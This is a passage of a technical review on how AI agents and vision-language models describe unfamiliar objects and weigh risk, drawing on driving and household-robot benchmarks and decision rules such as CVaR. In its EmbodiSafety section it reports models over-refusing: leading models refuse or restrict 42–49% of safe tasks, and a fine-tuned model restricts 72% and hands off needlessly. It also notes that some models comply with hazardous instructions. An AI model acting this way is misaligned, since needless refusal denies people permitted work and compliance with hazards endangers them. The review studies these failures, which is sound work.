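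Two objects can safely share a description if each action has the same regret for both. Shifting probability from one object to the other then does not change the agent's choice, whatever else it suspects. The crate and the person do not meet this condition, because the regret of driving over the crate is 36 and the regret of driving over the person is 891.

The method also assumes that the list of responses is complete. The car that had to cross a river by ferry needed to drive onto a boat, which is not an option for a classifier built to choose between slowing, stopping and swerving.

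### A command assistant that asks what the user meant

Liu and colleagues' example of working backwards is CML (Command Matching and Learning), a program that Mazumder, Liu and colleagues built before the framework existed and described in *Building an Application Independent Natural Language Interface* (2019). CML takes a typed request and finds the matching action in an application. The application's developer writes a few seed commands for each action in ordinary English, with blanks for the details. For a lighting system, one might be "switch off the light in X1", where X1 is a place.

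For CML, a novelty is a request it cannot match to a seed command. Suppose a user asks it to turn off the light in the kitchen, and no seed command contains "turn off". CML identifies which parts of the request it can and cannot interpret, and which known commands are closest. It can identify the light and the kitchen, but not the action. It then offers three likely meanings: switch the light off, switch it on or change its colour. When the user picks one, CML adds "turn off the light in X1" to the seed commands for that action, so it can interpret the request from then on.

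CML produces a description with very little detail. The description includes nothing about what turning a light off involves, and does not need to, because CML only has to choose among the actions the application offers. CML also treats every novelty as relevant, which is reasonable for a program that receives only requests.

One version of CML measures how close two commands are by Jaccard similarity, the number of words they share divided by the number of different words in the two combined. The request to turn off the light shares five of seven words with "switch off the light in X1", a similarity of 0.71. "Switch on the light in X1" scores four of eight, or 0.50, and "change the X1 light to X2" scores three of nine, or 0.33. The ranking is correct, but "switch on", the opposite of what the user wants, comes second. If the user had asked CML to kill the light, switching it off and switching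 it on would have tied at four of seven words, unless the program's dictionary of synonyms distinguished them. Asking the user is a sensible way to break such a tie.

Too many questions can also annoy people, so CML limits how many it asks. When it is very unsure what a request means, it asks the user to rephrase it instead of offering a list of options, because irrelevant options might make the user lose confidence in the program.

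Mazumder and colleagues tested CML on requests written by five graduate students, 313 for a program that arranges coloured blocks on a grid and 206 for one that designs web pages. The Jaccard version handled 67.7% of the block requests and 80.6% of the web requests correctly. Learning from users' answers raised these figures to 68.7% and 84.0%. The gains were small partly because few test requests resembled ones CML had just learned.

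The students also wrote requests that the programs could not carry out, and CML did worse on these. One version of CML recognised only a third of the 42 such requests for the block program as impossible and matched the rest to some action. One request was to move the green block to the first row. The program represented positions only as coordinates, so it could not interpret "first row", and CML matched the request to the command for removing a block. CML asks users to confirm its matches, but it treats no reply as confirmation.

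Liu and colleagues note that a pretrained language model could do the matching. It would easily handle "turn off", but it would still have to detect when a request matches nothing the application can do.

### Describing a novelty by its effect on a plan

CML chooses one action at a time. An agent that follows a long plan can also describe a novelty by its effect on the plan. Goel and colleagues arrived at the four types in the previous section this way. In their definitions, K is what the agent knows, and ν (the Greek letter nu) is a description of something the agent cannot derive from K. K + ν is the agent's knowledge after adding that description. A plan is "available" from K if the agent can derive it from K, and it "works" if carrying it out completes the task. The length of a plan P, written n(P), is its number of steps.

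| Type | Definition | In plain words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibitive | No plan available from K works, but some plan available from K + ν does | The agent cannot finish without understanding the novelty |
| Obstructive | ν makes the execution of some action fail | Something the agent knows how to do stops working |
| Beneficial | Some working plan P′ from K + ν has n(P′) < n(P) for every working plan P from K | Understanding the novelty gives the agent a shorter way |
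| Nuisance | For every working plan P′ from K + ν, some working plan P from K has n(P) ≤ n(P′) | The agent does at least as well without it |

Goel and colleagues illustrate the types in a simulated world based on the game Minecraft, in which an agent gathers materials and crafts them into a pogo stick. The agent knows everything in this world until a stranger, called the supplier, appears. If the agent can now get some ingredient only from the supplier, the supplier is a prohibitive novelty. If the supplier gives away finished pogo sticks, it is beneficial, and if it has no effect on the task, it is a nuisance.

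In another version, the supplier offers a pogo stick in exchange for all the ingredients the agent would have used to make one. Trading is no quicker than crafting, so the agent may ignore the offer and keep crafting. If crafting then fails, Goel and colleagues class the novelty as obstructive, and the agent makes a new plan that uses the trade it learned about earlier.

The supplier could look the same in every version, so the agent can't tell its type from its appearance. The agent can discover the obstructive type when an action fails, but the definitions of the other types compare plans made with and without ν, and the agent can make that comparison only after finding out what ν is. When Goel and colleagues' agent first meets a new actor, it therefore spends a short, limited time trying actions that work on actors it knows, which lets it learn about the trade before it needs it.

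Boult and colleagues use "nuisance" differently, for a novelty on which two measures of regret disagree. The box of concrete is a nuisance in their sense but obstructive in Goel and colleagues' sense, because driving on fails. Boult and colleagues' closest category to Goel and colleagues' nuisance is a managed novelty, which leaves the agent with almost no regret. A free pogo stick that the agent walks past would not be a managed novelty, because the agent would have done better to take it.

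An earlier system from the same research group, described in Muhammad, Sarathy and colleagues (2021), *A Novelty-Centric Agent Architecture for Changing Worlds*, sorts novelties more simply, as beneficial, detrimental or irrelevant. The agent then uses, circumvents or avoids them. To characterise a novelty, the agent adds the new observation to its knowledge and works out what follows. If the observation contradicts its beliefs, the agent first drops as few of them as it can to remove the contradiction.

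In one of their tests, a fence appears around the crafting table just as the agent has collected all its ingredients. The agent has never encountered a fence, but it knows that the fence is a material, and it assumes that it can break any material it doesn't know to be unbreakable. It plans a route through the fence, breaks the fence and finishes the pogo stick. Over 50 trials the agent took an average of 90.4 steps with the fence and 87.7 without it. Muhammad and colleagues point out that such assumptions may be wrong. In this world a wrong assumption does little harm, because the agent finds out when the fence does not break and can treat that as another novelty.

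### How much a description helps

If characterisation is a separate step, telling an agent what has changed should improve its performance, even without advice on how to respond. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, using language models that work by typing commands at a computer terminal. They took tasks that a model had already solved and identified a condition the solution depended on, such as permission to write to a certain folder. They then changed the environment so that the condition no longer held, while keeping the task possible. Most of these changes would count as obstructive in Goel and colleagues' terms.

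Seven models attempted 345 pairs of original and altered tasks from three collections. Average success fell from 84.1% on the original tasks to 53.4% on the altered ones in the first collection, from 63.6% to 37.6% in the second and from 56.2% to 39.8% in the third. Even GPT-5.5, which scored highest on all the original tasks, fell from 97.0% to 74.5% in the first collection.

In another version, the instructions stated what had changed but did not suggest what to do about it. Singh and colleagues measured the share of the lost success that this recovered:

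share recovered = (success when told − success when not told) / (success on the original task − success when not told)

If a model solved 80% of the original tasks, 50% of the altered ones and 70% of the altered ones when told of the change, the share of the loss recovered would be two thirds. Across the models, telling them recovered a substantial part of the loss. The models' records suggest why. Models that had not been told often came across evidence of the change, such as an error message. The better ones used it to work out what was wrong and revise their approach. The weaker ones tended to repeat commands that had already failed, and then gave up without working out what was wrong.

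### Where descriptions fail

Descriptions based on resemblance are the easiest to get wrong. Liu and colleagues describe a car that has driven safely over shiny black patches of road many times, then slips on one that looks the same but has less grip. After the accident, the car might slow down for every shiny black patch, which is safer but still relies on appearance. Liu and colleagues warn that applying earlier knowledge to a badly characterised situation can do harm, which researchers call negative transfer.

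Whether an agent can safely treat an object like something it resembles depends on the response. A car that mistakes a wild boar for a pig will probably do the right thing, since both are heavy animals that may run in any direction, but a car that mistakes a boulder for a crumpled cardboard box will not, because it can drive over only the box. Designers can work backwards from the response to find how two things have to be alike.

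The agent has to judge whether an object is relevant before it understands the object. Liu and colleagues' examples rely on things that an agent can establish early. A car can ignore objects in shop windows because of where they are, and the greeting robot can ignore a new object if it is inanimate. But deciding that something is inanimate already involves describing it, and Liu and colleagues accept that the agent must gather some information about an object to judge its relevance. They also say a car should attend to objects that may yet appear on the road. To know whether an unfamiliar machine on the pavement is one of these, the car has to know whether the machine can move by itself.

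An early judgement that something is irrelevant can also go out of date. The supplier mattered a great deal, but only once crafting failed. An agent can keep a brief record of what it ignored and reconsider those things if the object does something new or the plan stops working. This takes far less effort than investigating every novelty, though the record is useful only if the agent noted the right things.

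An agent can often describe an object it has no concept of, because it can still have concepts for the object's properties. Muhammad and colleagues' agent had no concept of a fence, but it knew enough about materials and about breaking them to describe one. The most serious objection, that description seems to require the knowledge whose absence made the object novel, therefore often fails. The agent does still need a great deal of knowledge about the world before it can characterise anything, as Liu and colleagues themselves say.

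Inference is not enough when the agent has no knowledge of the property that matters. From the rule that only material objects have a location, the same agent could infer that a new axe was a material object, but not that it might break things nothing else would break. When a new kind of tree gave more wood than the others, the agent kept cutting the trees it knew, so it finished the task more slowly than it could have. If only the new trees had been available, it would not have known what to do with them unless it could recognise them as trees.

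An agent can also miss a change completely because it lacks the relevant concept. In tests by an outside team, the agent detected between 90% and 100% of new kinds of object, depending on difficulty, but only 64% to 68% of changes to the properties of familiar objects. It missed a change to the material of the boundary walls, for example, because it had no expectations about what walls were made of. Goel and colleagues accordingly describe what an agent can represent as a hard limit on the novelties it can capture. Their own agent has trouble with novelties that only its vision system detects, because that system passes on only a label linking the image to the scene, with no information about what the new thing is like.

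Some recent agents can extend their own categories. *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) describes one built for ARC-AGI-3, a set of games in which the player is told neither the rules nor the goal. The agent keeps provisional notes in English on what objects are in the game, along with a Python program that predicts what each action will do. It also records the result of each action on each type of object. The agent assumes that the same action in the same circumstances always has the same result, so mixed results suggest that it has put two different kinds of object in one category. It then looks for a property that separates them.

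The agent also uses the record to choose what to try next. Each combination of object type, action and circumstances gets a priority of 1 − m / (1 + n), where n is the number of times the agent has tried it and m is how often the most common result occurred. A combination tried once has a priority of 0.5. Ten trials with the same result every time give 0.09, and ten trials that split six to four give 0.45. The agent therefore concentrates on combinations it has hardly tested and those whose results it cannot explain with its categories.

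With this system, Claude Opus 4.8's score rose from 1.5% to 78.4% and GPT-5.5's from 0.5% to 84.3%. The score measures how efficiently a language model plays compared with people. Removing the record of uncertain effects lowered the score by 20 points. An agent can thus build descriptions that its designers never supplied. However, Courtis and colleagues allowed it up to 2,000 actions in each game, and a mistake wasted only some of them, whereas a self-driving car needs a description of an unknown object in its lane before it acts.

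## How well can current AI models describe an object they do not recognise?

A car can't experiment on an unknown object as the game-playing agent did, but it can draw on what people have written about such objects. A vision-language model learns from very large collections of images and text, and can then describe a scene or answer questions about it. A car detector with classes only for vehicles, people and signs has no label for a kangaroo, but a vision-language model can often name the animal and add that it may hop into the road.

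Designers can characterise an unfamiliar object by asking a vision-language model about it in plain English, which is much easier than building the classifiers that Liu and colleagues proposed.

It also changes what counts as novel. The kangaroo is new to the detector, but an agent with a vision-language model may already have a good deal of information about kangaroos. Most of the tests below use things missing from a detector's list of classes, or hazards that arise from ordinary objects. They seldom use anything that would also be new to the language model.

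### Familiar objects in an unfamiliar combination

*Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023), some of the first work on this problem, started from two failures of Tesla cars. In one, a car's Autopilot disengaged because of a truck carrying traffic lights that were not in use. In the other, a car braked dangerously because of a picture of a stop sign on a billboard. Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues call such scenes semantic anomalies.

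Like the deer in the city street, these scenes combine familiar things in an unfamiliar way. The car has encountered many trucks and traffic lights, and its detector labels both correctly. The car goes wrong because it misses how the two are related. The truck is carrying the traffic light, so the light does not control traffic.

Elhafsi and colleagues built a monitor that looks for such relations. Twice a second, an object detector that accepts any list of phrases turns the camera image into short descriptions, such as "a car on the road". A language model, text-davinci-003, then assesses whether each object is common on roads, whether it could influence the car, whether the car can drive safely near it, and whether it could cause an unsafe manoeuvre. The model then labels the scene normal or anomalous.

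They tested the monitor in a driving simulator, with pictures of stop signs, traffic lights on trucks, and strange objects such as an elephant or a boat in the next lane. They compared it with the Mahalanobis distance and with SCOD, which estimates how uncertain the car's object detector is:

| | Stop signs on billboards caught | Traffic lights on trucks caught | Strange objects caught | False alarms |
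| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language model | 94% | 84% | 100% | 22% |
| SCOD | 13% | 63% | 7% | 7% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 31% | 47% | 67% | 21% |

Elhafsi and colleagues counted an anomaly as caught if the monitor flagged it at any moment while it was in view, but they counted false alarms look by look, which favours every monitor in the table. A monitor that flagged 22% of looks at random would catch 92% of anomalies that stayed in view for ten looks, the same as the language model's overall detection rate. Random flagging probably doesn't explain the language model's result, though, because the Mahalanobis detector had almost the same false-alarm rate and caught only 48% of anomalies.

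Most of the monitor's mistakes came from the descriptions it received. When Elhafsi and colleagues replaced those descriptions with correct ones from the simulator, the language model caught every anomaly and its false-alarm rate fell to 8%. On a separate test of finding the object detector's mistakes, however, the language model caught 9%, while SCOD, one of the older detectors, caught 80% with a similar false-alarm rate.

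A second experiment shows that a sensible description of an object may not predict whether a robot will succeed at its task. A robot arm had to put coloured blocks into bowls while another object lay on the table. The language model flagged 86% of the objects chosen to resemble a block or bowl, such as a spatula with a square purple head, and 16% of the others. People would have flagged much the same objects. But in the runs with look-alikes, the model had flagged the object in 83% of failed runs and 90% of successful ones. The robot often failed for reasons unrelated to the look-alike, such as repeatedly reaching for an empty part of the table.

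### Hazards in dashcam videos

*COOOL* (Challenge Of Out-Of-Label; AlShami, Kalita and colleagues, 2024) contains 200 dashcam clips from real roads, with hazards such as kangaroos, wild boars, plastic bags and smoke, along with ordinary cars and pedestrians. Co-author Terrance Boult also worked on the formal theories of novelty.

Competitors had to determine when the driver began to react, which objects were hazardous and what those objects were. The organisers supplied a box around every object, so nobody had to find the objects in the first place. For driver reaction, the score is the share of video frames judged correctly. For the other two tasks it is

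score = correct answers / max(number of true hazards, number of guesses)

so a system that names three objects when only one is a hazard gets at most a third. The overall score is the average of the three.

The winning entry, described in *Addressing Out-of-Label Hazard Detection in Dashcam Videos* (Duong and Gomez-Krämer, 2025), scored 0.573, against 0.256 for the organisers' simple baseline. The runner-up among 32 teams, described in *Zero-shot hazard identification in Autonomous Driving* (Picek, Čermák and Hanzl, 2024), scored 0.518. It scored 0.821 for driver reaction, 0.570 for locating the hazard and only 0.162 for naming it. Duong and Gomez-Krämer published only overall scores, but their partial runs imply about 0.83 for driver reaction, 0.59 for locating the hazard and 0.30 for naming it.

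The figure for driver reaction is less impressive than it looks, because Picek and colleagues found that a system which assumed the driver had been reacting since the first frame would score 0.688. Their method for locating hazards was also crude, since it counted everything as a hazard except the usual kinds of traffic and anything that hardly moved across the picture.

The naming score is hard to interpret because it depends on exact words. The scoring program searched the first 35 characters of a caption for the official label, so "large hopping animal" would earn nothing if the label was "kangaroo". Competitors wrote captions to suit this rule. Duong and Gomez-Krämer filled the 35 characters with the highest-scoring words, and acknowledged that this could make the captions harder to read. Picek and colleagues scored 0.069 when they asked their model for a sentence and 0.162 when they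 asked for five likely labels. For one bush, the five labels were "vehicle bush animal obstacle hazard". A car cannot choose a response from that list because it includes both a bush, which will stay still, and an animal, which may move.

*Towards a Multi-Agent Vision-Language System for Zero-Shot Novel Hazardous Object Detection* (Shriram, Perisetla and colleagues, 2025) replaced the word search with a comparison against free-text descriptions written by people. A program converts each description and the model's answer into lists of numbers, then uses them to measure how close the two are in meaning. This gives credit for synonyms, but it may also score "a bag in the road" and "a child in the road" as similar because they share most of their words, even though they call for different actions.

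The competitors used small models from 2024 or earlier, so current models might do much better on the same clips.

### Naming a hazard and acting on it

Newer tests cover robots in homes and workplaces, and some of them separate recognising a hazard from responding to it. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents ASIMOV-2.0, a test developed mainly at Google DeepMind. Two of its parts, 319 written scenarios and 287 generated videos, are based on injury reports collected in about 100 American hospitals. One report describes a three-year-old with a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The third part has 164 images in which a model must point to objects that a robot can handle within stated limits, such as a maximum weight.

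GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the likely injury in 92.3% of the written scenarios on average. They did worse at judging the effects of actions, with top scores of 74% for how an action would change the risk and 66% for how severe an injury might be afterwards. Recognition was also weaker in video, by 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5. On the images, even the best model broke the robot's stated limits 38.6% of the time. Written scenarios already contain the description that an agent would have to produce for itself, which probably explains some of the difference.

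*IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) puts models in charge of a simulated household robot in 161 scenarios containing 388 safety risks. Some risks appear only as the robot works. For example, a robot told to put an apple on a plate may open the cabinet and find that the plate is dirty. It has to clean the plate before putting the apple on it, and cleaning it afterwards counts as a failure.

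GPT-4o completed 81.3% of its tasks but only 33.8% safely. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 78.8%, and 42.5% safely. Gemini dealt with 90.5% of the risks it could fix after a risky step, for example by turning off a stove, but only 30.3% of those it had to prevent beforehand. Telling the models to list the hazards before planning raised Gemini's 30.3% to 62.9%. The same instruction cut GPT-4o's task completion to 53.8% and left its safe completion unchanged.

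When Lu and colleagues told the models exactly which safety conditions to meet, GPT-4o met 91.2% of them and Gemini 92.2%. They conclude that the main difficulty is noticing hazards. But an instruction to make sure the stove is off includes both the hazard and the response, so the result does not show that a model that notices a hazard will respond correctly.

Other tests suggest that models have problems at that later step. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviews the AGENTSAFE benchmark, which scores perception, planning and execution separately. Some models with strong perception still refused almost none of its hazardous instructions.

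The most recent of these tests also has scores for much newer models. Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiSafety*, gave models 1,092 tasks with a single image and 540 with a sequence of images. The model has to choose a type of response: proceed, refuse, ask for missing information, or proceed with precautions. In the sequences it can also recover from a failure by itself or hand over to a person. It must then identify the hazard and propose a workable next step. Each column below counts only answers that also passed the checks before it:

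| | Right response | Hazard also identified | Workable step also proposed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5, single images | 72.6% | 69.6% | 56.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra, single images | 70.6% | 67.7% | 55.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, sequences | 72.4% | 67.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, sequences | 72.6% | 65.6% | 57.2% |

On single images, both models identified the hazard in about 96% of the cases where they had chosen the right response. They then failed to propose a workable step in almost a fifth of those. This failure was most common when a robot should proceed with precautions. In the sequences, GPT-6 Astra's handling failed in 27.1% of such cases even though it had chosen the right response and identified the hazard. The table does not show whether models identified the hazard when they chose the wrong response, because Cui and colleagues did not check this.

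When the leading models made errors, they were usually too cautious. On single images, Claude Opus 5.5 never agreed to a harmful request, and it proceeded without a needed safeguard in 4.6% of cases. But it refused, questioned or restricted 49.2% of the tasks it could have safely carried out as asked. GPT-6 Astra did so for 41.7%. The right response was much clearer to people. When three further experts labelled a sample of the single-image tasks, their majority label matched the official answer 94.0% of the time.

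Part of each score also comes from the instruction alone. GPT-5.6 scored 50.3% on the single-image tasks with the image and 32.3% without it. For example, a model can infer a hazard from a request to hand someone a knife without seeing the knife.

### How descriptions go wrong

Elhafsi and colleagues' monitor sometimes received descriptions of things that were not there. In one simulated scene, the object detector reported a real stop sign as a picture on a billboard, although there was no billboard. This error is dangerous because a car acting on the description might ignore the sign. Shriram and colleagues guard against invented objects by running two models and keeping only the hazards that both models list. The check also removes hazards that a model has inferred without seeing them, some of which may be real.

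An accurate description can also lead to a bad conclusion. Elhafsi and colleagues' language model once received a correct description of a stop sign on a billboard but classified the scene as normal, explaining that a self-driving car should be able to obey stop signs. In another scene, it flagged a roadside building as something that might block the car's view. Listing the same objects in a different order reversed both verdicts. The explanations sounded reasonable each time, so a plausible explanation is poor evidence that a verdict is right.

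Turning an image into words loses information too. Lu and colleagues let models write a caption of the scene before identifying its hazards, and most did no better or did worse. Drawing boxes around the visible objects helped far more, raising the share of hazards Gemini 2.5 Pro identified from 47.8% to 65.7%. Captions tended to leave out exactly how objects were placed, which matters because a bottle of oil, for example, is a hazard on the stove but not on a shelf.

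Small objects are a particular problem on the road because objects look smaller from far away. More than 10,000 of COOOL's annotations cover an area smaller than 50 by 50 pixels. When Shriram and colleagues' system matches descriptions to objects, it excludes image regions of 35,000 pixels or less because matches on them are unreliable. A square region must be at least 188 pixels wide to be matched. An object that looks 188 pixels wide from 10 metres away looks only 47 pixels wide from 40 metres.

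Suppose a car travelling at 10 metres per second can describe an object it does not recognise only from 10 metres away. Braking firmly, at 7 metres per second squared, it needs about 7 metres to stop. That leaves about 3 metres, or 0.3 seconds, to produce the description and act on it. Elhafsi and colleagues' monitor checked the scene only once every half second, and the language model needed further time to answer. A late description can still be useful if the planner has kept a safe manoeuvre available while waiting for it.

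There is little direct evidence on delay. ASIMOV-2.0 tests how accurately models can identify the last moment at which a robot could have prevented an injury, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.75 seconds on average. This measures how well a model judges timing in a recorded clip, not how long it takes to respond. In IS-Bench, only the robot's own actions change the surroundings, so a hazard does not develop while the model decides what to do.

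### Whether larger models will close the gaps

There are fairly strong reasons to expect improvement, since many of the errors are failures of perception or common sense, and larger models are usually better at both. In ASIMOV-2.0, the smaller and faster models generally scored below the large ones. In Cui and colleagues' single-image test, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40.8%, GPT-5.5 scored 48.5%, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored about 56%. Elhafsi and colleagues used a language model that is now several generations old, and they expected models that can take images directly to lose less information.

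Newer and larger models do not always do better. On Cui and colleagues' image sequences, GPT-5.5 scored 60.9%, GPT-5.6 57.4% and GPT-6 Astra 57.2%. In *IS-Bench*, the three sizes of the open model InternVL3 safely completed 19.9%, 23.6% and 32.3% of tasks, but the largest dealt with only 18.3% of the risks that required action beforehand, compared with 21.7% for the smallest. The larger versions were better at putting things right afterwards, but an agent that meets an unknown object may have no chance to do that.

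Longer reasoning has mixed effects. In ASIMOV-2.0, it generally reduced violations of the robot's limits, especially for small models, although the GPT models did not improve consistently between medium and high reasoning effort. *OODBench* (2026) tests models on images unlike their usual training data. Step-by-step reasoning raised Gemini's accuracy on the harder unfamiliar images from 57.0% to 68.9% but lowered it on the easier ones from 77.3% to 68.6%. It also lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on familiar images from 86.7% to 70.8%. Longer reasoning also takes more time, and a moving car may need to respond sooner.

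Training a model for a specific task can help more than making it larger. Jindal and colleagues trained a robotics model with just 200 added examples of objects and limits, and it then broke the limits less often than any of the large general models. Its reasoning also became about half as long. Cui and colleagues trained a model with only 4 billion parameters that chose the right response to 79.0% of single images, more than Claude Opus 5.5 did. On sequences, however, it restricted 71.9% of the harmless tasks. It also handed over to a person in 55.6% of the cases it could have resolved by itself, up from 7.1% before training.

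Some gaps in a model's description are due to information missing from the image. A larger model would still describe the box of concrete as an ordinary cardboard box, because the concrete is not visible.

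## How can risk be estimated for something never met before?

After describing an unfamiliar object as well as it can, an agent must still judge where each of its actions might lead. Its past experience helps little because it has never acted near such an object. As Boult and colleagues noted, nobody can know the risk of an unknown state in advance. If a car learns how bad it is to hit the box of concrete by hitting it, that knowledge comes too late to prevent the collision.

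Before acting, the agent can calculate risk only from its own beliefs about what the object might be and how bad the consequences of each action would be, so the quality of the estimate depends on how accurate those beliefs are.

Risk depends on the action as well as the object. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026), which deals with household robots, defines a hazard by the state of the scene and what the robot intends to do in it. A pan of hot oil, for example, is not a hazard when the robot is dusting a shelf in the next room. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) applies a similar idea to software agents that send commands to other programs. Its evaluators judge a risky command by how likely a bad outcome is and whether it would be mild or severe.

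### Four rules for the same beliefs

Suppose the car with the unknown object in its lane is 90% sure that the object is a bag, and gives a concrete block 9.5% and a child 0.5%. With the same invented losses as before, four decision rules give these results (the lowest loss in each row is in bold):

| Rule | Continue | Pass slowly | Brake hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected loss | 9.75 | **1.59** | 10 |
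| Worst case | 1,000 | 100 | **10** |
| Average loss over the worst 5% | 145 | 11.8 | **10** |
| Average loss over the worst 10% | 97.5 | **6.9** | 10 |

For passing slowly, the expected loss is 0.90 × 1 + 0.095 × 2 + 0.005 × 100 = 1.59.

The worst-case rule compares only the largest loss each action could bring. It uses no probabilities, so it would still favour braking if the chance of a child were one in a billion.

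The last two rows use conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst fraction α of cases. When the car passes slowly, the worst 5% of cases consists of the whole 0.5% for the child and 4.5 of the 9.5 percentage points for the block:

(0.005 × 100 + 0.045 × 2) / 0.05 = 11.8

The worst 10% includes the rest of the block's probability, and the average loss falls to 6.9. Braking gives a loss of 10 in every case, so it is the preferred action only when α is below about 6.1%. *RCSP* (2026), a planner for robots that move among moving obstacles, also counts part of an outcome when the cut-off falls inside it. CVaR equals the expected loss when α is 100% and approaches the worst-case loss as α shrinks.

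A simpler measure, value-at-risk, is the loss that the agent will exceed with probability at most α. *Risk-Aware Robot Control in Dynamic Environments Using Belief Control Barrier Functions* (2025) defines both measures and recommends them over the mean when rare outcomes matter. But the two can differ greatly. The 5% value-at-risk of passing slowly is only 2, because hitting the child is the only outcome with a larger loss, and it would still be 2 if that loss were a million.

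Other planners consider both the average outcome and the worst outcomes. *RiSE-Drive* (2026) ranks a car's possible plans by their average outcome and adds two penalties. One is for how much worse the worst outcomes are than the average, and the other is for how much the results vary between plausible futures. With only the first penalty, weighted by λ, passing slowly would score 1.59 + λ(11.8 − 1.59). The car would pass slowly if λ were below 0.82 and brake if it were higher.

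Penalising variation can make a robot reject the better action. Suppose one action always causes 10 units of damage, and another causes either 0 or 10 with equal probability. The second is never worse, but its mean plus its variance is 5 + 25 = 30, compared with 10 for the first, so a rule that minimises this sum would reject it. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, argue that a robot's risk measure should satisfy a set of axioms, one of which rules out this result. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) satisfies them all.

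If the probabilities and losses are right, choosing the action with the lowest expected loss gives the lowest total loss over many encounters. The main reason to depart from that rule here is that nobody measured the 0.5% probability that the object is a child. But with the block's probability held at 9.5%, the child's would have to reach 9%, 18 times the car's estimate, before braking had the lower expected loss. The choice is much more sensitive to a possibility missing from the list.

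### Keeping some belief for "something else"

Suppose the car adds a fourth possibility, "something else", under which passing slowly costs 1,000 and braking still costs 10. A live power cable might be an example. If the car gives this possibility a probability of s and scales down the others to make room, the expected loss of passing slowly is

(1 − s) × 1.59 + s × 1,000

This equals 10 when s is 8.41 / 998.41, or about 0.84%. A car that is 99% sure its list is complete should therefore brake.

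Describing the object better would hardly change this. Even if the car could rule out every listed object except a bag, the threshold would rise only from 0.84% to 0.90%. The decision depends almost entirely on the probability the car assigns to objects that are not on its list.

The car could estimate s from a record of what earlier unidentified objects turned out to be. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.84% of such objects are unlisted, it would need a record of about 355 objects, all of them on the list. A fleet of cars could collect such a record, but it would apply only to roads where similar objects appear.

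*READY or Not* (2026), a paper on testing software agents before companies use them, warns that estimates of tail risk are weak when few test cases fall in the tail. It therefore requires an upper confidence limit as well as a best estimate. The limit is calculated by repeatedly resampling the test cases, but resampling cannot produce a loss larger than any in the original test. The paper also advises reporting a risk figure as conditional when it depends on an assumed value. The 0.84% threshold is conditional on the invented loss of 1,000, and with a loss of 100 it would be about 8.5%.

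Simulation has a similar limit. *RCSP* samples possible movements of the obstacles and shows that, with enough samples, its estimate of the risk comes close to the risk implied by its model, but taking more samples does not account for movements that the model cannot generate.

An agent can sometimes bound an unknown risk by using a related distribution that it does know, as *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) does, but it needs a limit on how much the two distributions can differ. In the lane, if up to one percentage point of the bag's probability might belong to the child, the average loss over the worst 5% of outcomes for passing slowly could be 31.4 instead of 11.8. When an object is entirely new, the agent may have no good grounds for choosing this limit.

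The unlisted possibility favours braking only because the example assumes that passing would then be dangerous and stopping would be safe. Other unlisted possibilities might favour passing. If rocks are still falling onto the road, for instance, stopping may carry a loss of 1,000 and passing slowly a loss of 10. If the car split the probability of "something else" equally between the two kinds, their effects would cancel out, and passing slowly would be the best choice for any s below 1.

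*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes the general difficulty as the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent has two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, but the agent cannot tell which is which. No decision rule can solve this without some assumption that connects the new situation to what the agent knows.

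Plaut and colleagues assume that if a mentor has shown the agent the right action in one state, the agent can reuse that action in a similar state at a limited extra risk. They call this local generalisation. The chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most L × D, where D is the distance between the states and L is a constant. For example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry similar risks of cancer if they are otherwise alike.

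Under this assumption, the distance from past experience limits how much higher the risk can be, but the limit is useful only for small distances. If L were 0.02, a distance of 9 would allow an extra 18 percentage points of risk. The distance also has to reflect danger, and a detector's novelty score often doesn't. For example, a child in an unfamiliar costume may be close to a bag in the detector's features.

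### Treating the stated goal as evidence

The losses, like the probabilities, are uncertain. Designers cannot set a loss for something they never thought of, and the agent's software may then supply an arbitrary one. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an imaginary engineer who rewards a robot for reaching a target quickly and for preferring dirt paths to grass, but forgets about lava. When the robot meets lava, its terrain classifier produces a meaningless label, which leads to an arbitrary reward, and the robot may drive into it.

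"Inverse Reward Design" proposes that the robot treat Alice's reward function as evidence of what she wants, taking into account the environment she designed it for. The training world had no lava, so a reward function that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour there as one that didn't mention it. The robot therefore can't infer from the omission that Alice doesn't mind lava.

In the mathematics, the reward for a route is wᵀφ, where φ counts the features of the route, such as squares of dirt and grass, and w gives the value of each. Alice writes the weights w̃, but what she really wants is w*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that she is more likely to write weights that lead to good behaviour in the training world:

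P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β w*ᵀφ̃)

Here φ̃ is the average feature count when the robot follows w̃ in training, and β expresses how good Alice is at designing rewards. By Bayes' rule, the robot's belief about what she wants is then

P(w* | w̃) ∝ P(w*) × exp(β w*ᵀφ̃) / Z(w*)

where Z adds up the same exponential over all the reward functions Alice could have written. The training world has no lava, so the lava count is zero whichever function she writes, and the weight on lava has no effect on the exponential or on Z. The robot learns about dirt and grass from Alice's choice, but its uncertainty about lava remains as wide as before.

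The robot also needs a planning rule that uses this uncertainty. Suppose a direct route crosses three squares of dirt and one of lava, while a detour crosses six squares of dirt. Each square of dirt has a value of −1, and the robot considers three values for lava equally likely:

| | Lava is −10 | Lava is 0 | Lava is +10 | Average | Worst |
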